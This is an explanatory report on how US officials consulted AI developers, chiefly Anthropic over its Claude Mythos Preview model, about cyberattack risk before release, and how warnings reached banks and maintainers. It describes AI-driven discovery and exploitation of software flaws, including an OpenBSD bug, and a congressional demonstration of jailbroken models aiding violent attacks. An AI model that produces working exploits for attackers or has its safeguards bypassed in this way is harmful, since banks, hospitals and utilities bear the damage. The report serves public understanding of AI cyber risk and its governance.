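# Government consultation with AI developers about cyberattack risk before a model is released

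## What officials and developers consult about, and who takes part

Since April 2026, national security and financial officials have talked with AI developers about cyberattacks before the developers release new models. The talks concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials want to know what an attacker could do with such a model, and how governments, banks and software makers should prepare before attackers gain access to it. Consultation here means any exchange about a model's risks before its release, from a phone call to shared testing. Most of it happens in private. Companies publish parts of their side, officials publish less, and much of what outsiders know comes from journalists quoting unnamed sources.

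### One flaw, two uses

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of those mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take it over. One example comes from OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for tight security. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets two computers tell each other which pieces of a transmission arrived and which went missing. The code keeps a list of the gaps. When a message reports a range of received data, the code checks that the end of the range is plausible but does not check the start.

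An attacker can therefore put the start of the range about two billion positions from where it belongs, which makes the arithmetic overflow (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The program's checks then place the number both below the gap and above everything already acknowledged, which should be impossible. The program deletes the only entry on its list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes the machine. Anyone who can connect to the machine can crash it repeatedly.

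For 27 years this flaw was a zero-day, a software flaw that has no patch because the people who could fix it don't know about it. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a flaw to break into or damage a system. In this case, the exploit is the malformed message. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched the flaw, but a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. Specialists call a flaw at this stage an N-day. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows an attacker where to look.

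Carlini and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. They put the program and its source code in a sealed-off environment and gave the model little more instruction than to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a demonstration exploit. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The same procedure would work for a criminal, who could use the exploit instead of reporting the flaw so that a maintainer can patch it.

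Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of AI models in the long run, though attackers could gain first if developers release the models carelessly. The outcome depends largely on how fast defenders can act, because they have to confirm a flaw, write a patch, ship it and get it installed on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

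Developers have two main ways to slow attackers down. The first is to use safeguards such as training, filters and account checks to stop a model from helping with attacks. These are hard to get right because a request to find flaws in OpenBSD looks much the same from a maintainer as from an attacker, and a filter strict enough to block the attacker will often block the maintainer too. The second is a limited release, in which selected organisations get the model before the public does, or instead of the public. This gives defenders time to find and patch flaws like the one in OpenBSD before everyone else can run the same search.

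### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release on 7 April 2026. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every leading operating system and browser, and that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits to search their own systems for vulnerabilities.

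The announcement also disclosed "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. It named no official and no agency.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as one of the primary reasons Anthropic limited its release. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times, although the test environment left out the sandbox that normally isolates the browser from the rest of the computer.

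These are a developer's claims about its own product, and outsiders could check very few of them at launch. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some claims difficult to verify. They instead published cryptographic fingerprints of their unpublished reports. Once a report is released, its fingerprint can show that the company already had it on a particular date, but until then outsiders can't use the fingerprint to check what the report says.

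Later outside evidence supports the claim about exploits better than the claim about discovery. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The British government's AI Security Institute also reported a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

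The evidence that Mythos is better at finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that high and critical vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code when they tried Mythos. Their lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that it found only one vulnerability. This is decent evidence that the earlier tools were already good. Because they may have left little to find, it doesn't count much against Mythos's ability. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just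 not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do and objecting that Anthropic withholds the details.

The headline counts also need care. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Its separate scan of open-source software allows a partial check. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% real but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap nearly five months after launch. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, while the maintainers put 51.3%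 there.

Repairs lagged far behind discovery. By 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, later counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger against 26,153 claimed findings. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and he could not reconcile the two counts. The pace of patching matters to officials at least as much as the model's skill, because a head start helps defenders only to the extent that they use it to patch flaws.

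Anthropic has widened access in steps. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after what it described as several weeks of close work with partners, software maintainers and the US government (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October it opened an expanded programme with three tiers of access, to which security professionals can apply.

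### The government bodies

Two of the American bodies involved have financial responsibilities. The Treasury manages the federal government's finances and leads federal work on cyber risk to the financial sector. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises many of the largest banks and can warn them directly about a threat.

Three others deal with security. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates the agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects military and classified networks, so it has expertise in both attack and defence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and similar services defend themselves. *Former national cyber director*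 (Walden, 2026), an opinion piece by a former acting National Cyber Director, reports that Anthropic briefed people at CISA on Mythos Preview.

The specialist tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older short name is more familiar. Its standing inside the government is shaky. White House officials told it in June to stop publishing its assessments, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, and PBS News' *AP sources*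 (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests frontier models and lacks regulatory powers. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and appears to carry more weight with the rest of its government.

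### Precedents, 2023–2025

Governments had asked developers about unreleased models before. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for security risks before release, partly through outside experts, and to share information about those risks with governments. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made some of this compulsory. Developers training models above a set amount of computing power had to report to the Commerce Department and include the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the government's testing centre continued. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre dates from 2023, made its first partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and kept much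 the same work under its new name. When Mythos Preview appeared, the US government therefore had a body able to test it, but no federal rule obliged Anthropic to submit it.

### What the government receives

Consultations differ most in what the government gets from them. It may get assurances from the developer, access to the model, or influence over who receives the model.

In a briefing, officials rely on the developer's description of a model and ask questions without testing it themselves. A briefing can happen within hours and needs no laboratory, but officials learn only what the company has measured and chooses to tell them. Officials who heard about Mythos Preview in early April had to form a view before most of the outside evidence appeared.

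Access to a model lets the government test it directly. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to write an exploit, testers learn about its safeguards, but the government also needs to know what an attacker could do after getting past them. Access does not give CAISI the power to stop anything, and Transformer points out that no federal agency or developer is legally required to listen to it.

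A government that has a say over who gets the model, whether through a request to the company or a legal order, has real influence over the release. The US government used this influence later in 2026, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, with little effect on the outcome.

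In April 2026, Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, that private individuals should not decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure, and he called for a public agency to oversee such choices. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, were instead concerned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation no matter which agency ran it, according to the Hindustan Times.

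## Calls and briefings before a launch

About a week before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of several technology companies by phone about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. CNBC first reported the call on 10 April 2026, three days after the launch, and Reuters relayed the story the same day (Varghese, 2026, *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*). Anthropic had been briefing officials separately, and later in April Anthropic and OpenAI both briefed congressional staff privately.

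### The Vance–Bessent call

The Reuters report lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and the heads of two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, which also relays the CNBC story, names the security executives as George Kurtz and Nikesh Arora and adds Elon Musk of the AI developer xAI.

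CNBC relied on two people who asked for anonymity because the matter was confidential. According to heise online, they said the participants discussed how secure the models were, how to use them safely, and how to respond if the technology came to favour attackers. The two reports that relay CNBC's story don't include any answers from the executives, mention a decision, or state whether Amodei described Mythos Preview on the call. He had commercial reasons to say little, since several competitors were listening. When Reuters asked about the call, Anthropic declined to comment and the other companies it listed did not immediately respond.

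In May *The Wall Street Journal* published a fuller account, carried by Mint as *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. It describes an April call on which Vance warned Altman, Amodei, Musk, Pichai and Nadella about cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. He said local governments were not equipped to handle such attacks. "We all need to work together on this," he said, according to people familiar with the matter. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also took part. An earlier White House briefing had helped raise Vance's concern, though the Journal does not say who gave it or when.

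CNBC and the Journal may be describing the same call. Both say Vance and Bessent spoke with the same five AI executives, and the Journal says top officials rarely speak to so many technology chiefs at once. But the Journal mentions no security companies, and in May it still called the conversation "recent". TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places the call in the same week as a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos through an outside vendor, so it probably took place after the launch. There may well have been two calls. If so, CNBC's report still shows that officials questioned the companies before the launch, but Vance's warning about banks and hospitals could have come from the later call.

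The Journal says that the April call prompted the administration's response to Mythos. The White House put Cairncross in charge, officials asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access, and the White House began considering an executive order. This is plausible, but officials were hearing about the model from several sources that month, so it is hard to say how much one call contributed. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) relays a September Journal report that instead traces the alarm to the preview and staged rollout of Mythos, after which officials held urgent calls around the clock for days.

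The administration still preferred informal contact. In late September, Vance was still arguing for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### Anthropic's own briefings

Anthropic says it gave the government a much more detailed account of Mythos Preview in separate briefings. An unnamed company official told Nextgov/FCW that the company briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities, offensive and defensive, "prior to any external release", and also held discussions with CISA and CAISI (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). A company official gave Axios much the same account, adding that the company was also briefing "a broader array of actors", whom the official did not identify (*Anthropic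 holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is the one named person who has confirmed the briefings. He said on 14 April that the company had briefed the Trump administration, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Briefed the Trump Administration on Mythos*. Several outlets reported the briefings, but all of their reports go back to Anthropic. CISA and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, did not immediately respond when Axios asked for comment on launch day.

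The timing is also unclear. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If "prior to any external release" means before those partners got it, the briefings began in March or earlier. If it means only before the public announcement, some private companies may have had the model before officials heard about it.

There is no public evidence that officials influenced who received the model, though an early briefing could have given them the chance. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had first tried Mythos internally and with an even smaller group. He said the feedback was "overwhelmingly clear" and that Anthropic then decided on the limited release. He did not mention any government advice.

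An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company also consulted the administration before previewing its most advanced cyber model, and that it limited access to the model.

A briefing did not necessarily lead to access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April, citing two unnamed sources, that CISA still did not have Mythos, although the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA therefore had Anthropic's briefing but could not run Mythos on the civilian networks the agency helps to defend.

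Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA had gotten full access about a week earlier, citing a US official and a second person, both unnamed. The official said the Office of the National Cyber Director still had not set clear terms for using it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

While Anthropic was briefing these officials, it was also in court against the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use AI systems for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to remove its software from their military work. Nextgov/FCW also reports that a White House order told all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools.

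Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In April, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a judge had blocked the designation from taking effect during the case. By 16 April, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Senator Warner's office wrote in a March letter (2026) that the designation had a "weak policy and legal rationale" and that the threat of similar sanctions would harm American companies abroad.

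The dispute affected who took part in the talks about Mythos. An administration official told Axios that there was progress with the White House but none with the Pentagon. On launch day, the Anthropic official who described the company's briefings would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon. Even so, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos.

The dispute also gave officials a reason to doubt what Anthropic told them, because a company fighting a government ban benefits if officials come to see its product as vital to national security. One administration official told Axios that Anthropic was using "fear tactics" about hacking to find "friendly ears in the government", and that the tactics were working.

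David Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic, made a similar point on his podcast, saying that whenever the company frightens people, they have to ask whether it is a tactic. But Fortune (2026) also quotes him saying that people should "take this seriously" in the case of Mythos. Officials had good reason to be suspicious, and because asking Anthropic more questions could not settle the matter, someone outside the company had to run the model.

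The official who described progress with the White House said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models, and gave the example of the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the electricity grid. Agencies asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how the executive branch runs, whether they could use Mythos, and the office replied that it was looking into the question.

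Discussions of the model's dangers overlapped with negotiations over whether the government would be Anthropic's customer. Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in April to discuss Mythos. According to the Journal, the two sides also used these conversations to try to end their feud.

The fight also made officials less willing to talk in public. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) described the subject as a "hot potato" for the administration, and several of its sources declined to comment because of the litigation. This is one reason so much of the public account comes from Anthropic and anonymous sources.

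### Closed briefings in Congress

On Thursday 23 April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) cites a committee aide as its source for the briefings. The evidence for them is firmer than for the Vance–Bessent call, because both companies confirmed taking part and the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, issued a statement.

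The aide said the companies discussed recent frontier models and what those models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The sessions also touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. OpenAI said it had held several briefings with House and Senate committees that week and one with the White House. Anthropic described its session as part of its regular contact with congressional staff.

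By then both companies had decided how to release their models. OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber. The staff could learn about the models and prepare for wider access, but they had no part in those decisions. Garbarino said that such contacts help the committee identify risks and make sure that Congress is "asking the right questions".

The committee's members reacted more strongly to a different briefing that month, on jailbroken models, whose built-in safeguards have been bypassed. They saw how such models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger spent a short time typing in questions and called what he saw "very scary". Another member, Andy Ogles, was struck by how much was available off the shelf. Members said the session made regulating AI feel more urgent.

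A demonstration like this lets officials see a model's output for themselves, but a striking example doesn't tell them how often the model succeeds.

### A briefing, step by step

These briefings had no settled procedure in the spring of 2026. In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the government was getting access to models through back channels, on terms set case by case. They quoted the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called the arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". The individual accounts still give a fair idea of how a briefing works.

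Either the government or the developer can ask for a briefing. Vance and Bessent questioned the executives on their call, while Anthropic says it made early contact with the government a priority. A developer that makes contact first can choose when to do it. Before launch, it may also be the only party that knows the model exists, so officials can't ask about the model until the developer tells them or they learn of it some other way.

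Officials also have to agree on who should question developers, and in 2026 they did not. In May, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reported that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. By June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He was holding his own technical meetings while Bessent and his allies complained that he lacked urgency. An analysis in Lawfare concluded that it was unclear who was leading the government's response. A developer could brief one of these offices without knowing whether the other would hear about it.

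The developer decides what to show officials in a briefing. Anthropic says it covered the "full capabilities" of Mythos Preview, but it has not said which results or documents officials saw. The figures it published at launch suggest what it could have shown them. For example, it reported that the model had reproduced vulnerabilities and built working demonstrations of how to exploit them on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases.

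Such figures can mislead without details of the test, such as the missing sandbox in Anthropic's Firefox experiment.

The developer may also offer a forecast, which is harder to check than a test score but can be more useful to officials because it estimates how long they have to prepare. Graham told Axios on launch day that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to eighteen months. A month later the Journal described a new OpenAI model, already previewed to a limited group, as having similar capabilities. Officials who had planned on even six months would have had much less time than they expected.

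In a voluntary briefing, officials can ask anything, but they can't compel the developer to answer, hand over its test logs or provide the model. The questions that became public were broad. The Office of the National Cyber Director met industry representatives on 28 April and later emailed questions to some companies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the office asked how to improve coordination with state and local governments and what federal role would be most helpful. It suggested a consortium of public and private bodies as one example.

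These are sensible policy questions, but the answers would not show whether a developer's claims about its model are true. To check those claims, officials would need to ask how many attempts each success took, what defences the test systems had, how many of the flaws outside reviewers had confirmed, and who already had access.

The government needs specialists to ask such questions and judge the answers, but it had been losing them. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce by April, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that the agency's resources were "more limited than I would like".

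**Passing on the warning.** Officials then have to warn the people who run the threatened systems. Bessent could quickly reach the largest banks, and he and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, met their chiefs on the day of the launch. The small hospitals and water plants that Vance worried about were harder to reach. Security teams at critical infrastructure organisations have often looked to CISA for threat intelligence and help setting priorities, but in April CISA had no access to the model and had lost staff.

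Congressional staff who attend a classified briefing can't pass its classified contents to a local water company. An agency would first have to turn the warning into advice it can share, such as which systems to patch or disconnect.

Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time". He said officials need staff to turn the tasks from each meeting into policy analysis and to talk to operators about how an attack would unfold in practice.

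Most of these conversations left little public record. Accounts of the Vance–Bessent call come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. After Amodei met Wiles and Bessent, the White House issued a statement that referred to "opportunities for collaboration" and "shared approaches and protocols". The passages quoted in AI Magazine's *Inside Anthropic CEO's Mythos Talk with the White House* contain no specific commitment by either side. The email with the cyber director's questions did not list its recipients, so it is unclear which companies received it.

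Public hearings leave a much better record than closed briefings. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains a transcript of the 4 June hearing, where the subcommittee questioned witnesses from Google, the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum and elsewhere about AI and cybersecurity. A developer could hardly discuss unpatched flaws in public, so some briefings have to be closed.

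The administration kept more than technical details secret. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models and would share it only with a select group of companies.

A private record would still help the government. Officials could compare what a developer told them before launch with what the model later did, and judge how far to trust that developer next time. The record would also help their successors. By June, Sacks had left his White House post, his fellow AI adviser Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and Cairncross's head of policy was planning to go.

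## How finance officials pass warnings to banks

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of several large banks and warned them about the model. Cyberattacks concern finance officials because banks depend on shared payment systems and software, so a successful attack on one bank or one of its suppliers can stop payments at many others.

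### Why one failure spreads

American banks send large payments to one another over Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. In October 2026, Fedwire handled an average of 927,264 transfers each business day, worth $4.94 trillion in total, according to Eurasia Review's *What If The World's Money Stopped Moving?* These figures measure traffic, so they give an idea of how much business an outage would stop, not how much money a thief could take.

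Suppose one bank is due to pay a second bank in the morning, and the second plans to use that money to pay a third in the afternoon. If the first bank's computers fail, the second has to find the money elsewhere or pay late, even though its own computers are working. The third bank may also have promised that money to someone else. Trades in shares and bonds can stall too, because the seller is waiting to be paid.

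Payment systems have failed before without AI being involved. In February 2021 an "operational error" at the Federal Reserve disrupted nearly all the services it provides to banks. The Fed restored Fedwire the same afternoon, but some other services were still down after 3 p.m., as The Hill reported in *Most Fed services restored after 'operational error' causes outages* (2021). A longer outage at the European Central Bank in February 2025 stopped T2, its counterpart to Fedwire, for ten hours and T2S, which settles securities trades, for eight.

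The Fed has a fallback in which one authorised person at a bank places a transfer offline and another verifies it. This takes longer than a normal transfer. It could help a single bank with an outage, but probably not many at once, because the Fed says in its guidance that the service can't accommodate widespread outages among its customers.

An attacker could also halt payments without breaking the payment system, and the first harm might be delay rather than theft. Eurasia Review points out that a bank with plenty of money and a working network may still have to hold its payments if it can't trust the credentials that authorise them.

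Many banks also run the same operating systems and open-source components, so one flaw can expose them all at once. In 2021 a bug in open-source software left hundreds of millions of devices vulnerable, as Gold (2026) notes in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, a CNN report.

Attackers can also steal a bank's data from its outside suppliers, where the bank's own defences don't protect it. In November 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, said it believed attackers had accessed marketing data held by its service providers, and that the data might include some customers' names and email addresses. Visa and Mastercard also reported incidents at outside providers, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard say third-party vendors targeted in cyberattack*. None of the three said that attackers had reached its payment systems.

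Fear of a payments outage seems to have helped draw Bessent into AI policy. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that he took up the subject after warnings about the Fed's payment rails, the systems that carry money between banks. She wrote that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would make it harder for them to send money. Her account relies on unnamed sources but is plausible, given whom Bessent chose to warn in April. However, banks' fear of an outage doesn't mean that anyone had found a flaw in Fedwire.

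### The meeting of 7 April

Bessent and Powell met the bankers at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they summoned Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. The invitations went out at short notice, when many of the executives were already in town for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an advocacy group for the biggest lenders. Regulators classify all of these banks as systemically important, meaning that they treat each bank's stability as a priority for the whole financial system.

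Only anonymous sources have described the meeting. They said the officials wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking steps to defend their systems. The Fed declined to comment, and the Treasury did not immediately respond to reporters. Neither Bloomberg's account nor the Reuters report that RTÉ published as *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* mentions a list of flaws, a set of systems to patch or a deadline.

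Bank chief executives decide how much money the security staff get and whether urgent repairs can interrupt other projects. A personal warning from the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair is a good way to change those decisions, even though it contains little technical advice. The Fed can also follow up, because its examiners know the banks' operations well.

Powell's presence made the warning easier to believe when some officials suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that his participation was a sign of concern about the whole financial system, unconnected to the administration's clashes with Anthropic.

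Bessent later called the meeting "less dramatic" than it had seemed, according to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*. But he also described the model as a "step change" and expected other companies to match it.

The bankers had few ways to check the warning themselves. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named as a partner at launch, so it was the only invited bank certain to have access to Mythos Preview, but its chief missed the meeting. Some of the others may have been among the roughly 40 further organisations with access, most of which Anthropic did not name. Anthropic's published examples were little help because none specifically concerned a financial institution. The closest was an attack on a web browser that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Such an attack threatens customers' accounts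 more than the payment system.

Three days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", a rare on-the-record account of the government's response. His version gives officials a larger role than Anthropic's, in which the company settled on a limited release after internal trials. Both could be true if Anthropic decided first and then assured officials that it would stick to its decision. Hassett did not say when the company had agreed.

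Other central banks acted within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April to discuss the risks from Mythos. Bloomberg, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Bank of England planned to ask senior bank and insurance executives how they were preparing. Both central banks chose a broader range of firms than Bessent and Powell, whose reported guests all ran very large banks.

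### From a warning to a patch

A bank that has the model can use it to search for flaws in software the bank wrote itself, then confirm and fix them. If the bank finds a flaw in a commercial product or an open-source component, it has to report the flaw and wait for the supplier or the volunteer maintainers to write a patch.

Open-source maintainers are the bottleneck in handling security reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving around nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 by August. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the private mailing list for security flaws in its core had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same vulnerabilities.

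A bank that reports a flaw therefore joins a queue. If it and five competitors scan the same component, they may lengthen the queue without finding anything new. Industry groups have started to pool the work. In June the Fintech Open Source Foundation, a forum for the financial sector, set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance. It was one of at least five coalitions that, over about two months, promised to help with AI-discovered flaws.

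Banks without the model can still strengthen their defenses. A week after the meeting, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell recommended steps for companies in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). A company should keep a complete inventory of its devices and programs, since it can't patch software it doesn't know it has. It needs enough trained staff to test patches and install them quickly, and it should press suppliers to promise secure development and prompt notice of incidents. It should also divide its network into sections and limit access to each, so that an intruder who exploits one flaw can't reach the whole network. Finally, it needs alarms tuned to its own systems and people ready to respond to them.

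Sullivan & Cromwell concede that none of this advice is new. It is still useful because dividing a network and watching for intruders can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has reported yet. But every item takes staff or bargaining power, and a small local bank has less of both than Citigroup. It often relies on outside suppliers for its main systems, so it may have to wait for them to install the patch.

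President Trump's executive order of 2 June was meant to help such banks. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, make it easier for community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate". That phrase gives officials a lot of discretion, and a small bank would still need someone to run the model and check its findings.

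### The Treasury clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the same order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, addresses duplicate work. In it, Trump told the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

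The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that organisations don't all scan the same code. It also finds flaws and confirms that they are real, decides which repairs matter most, and helps distribute the patches.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. A senior official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers was working to "triage, prioritize and fix" vulnerabilities. If those engineers write patches, Gold Eagle could spare maintainers some of the work of fixing vulnerabilities as well as sorting reports. But the White House would not name the participating companies, according to Gold, so outsiders can't tell how many engineers there are or what they have fixed. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that the system used the government's "existing authorities and resources",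 which suggests it came with no new powers or money.

By late summer the process worked roughly like this. Someone uses an AI model to find a flaw and submits a report. Gold Eagle's software checks the report and removes duplicates. If the report meets CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately before telling the public, it opens a case in VINCE, an older platform that CISA runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The work then passes to the supplier or maintainer, as it would have before Gold Eagle. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), CISA describes the software as a supplement to private companies' own handling of vulnerabilities, not a replacement.

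This would help with the problem Torvalds described, since a maintainer could get one checked report instead of ten copies, but it would not help the maintainer write the patch faster. Gold Eagle also mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything, as SC Media notes in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

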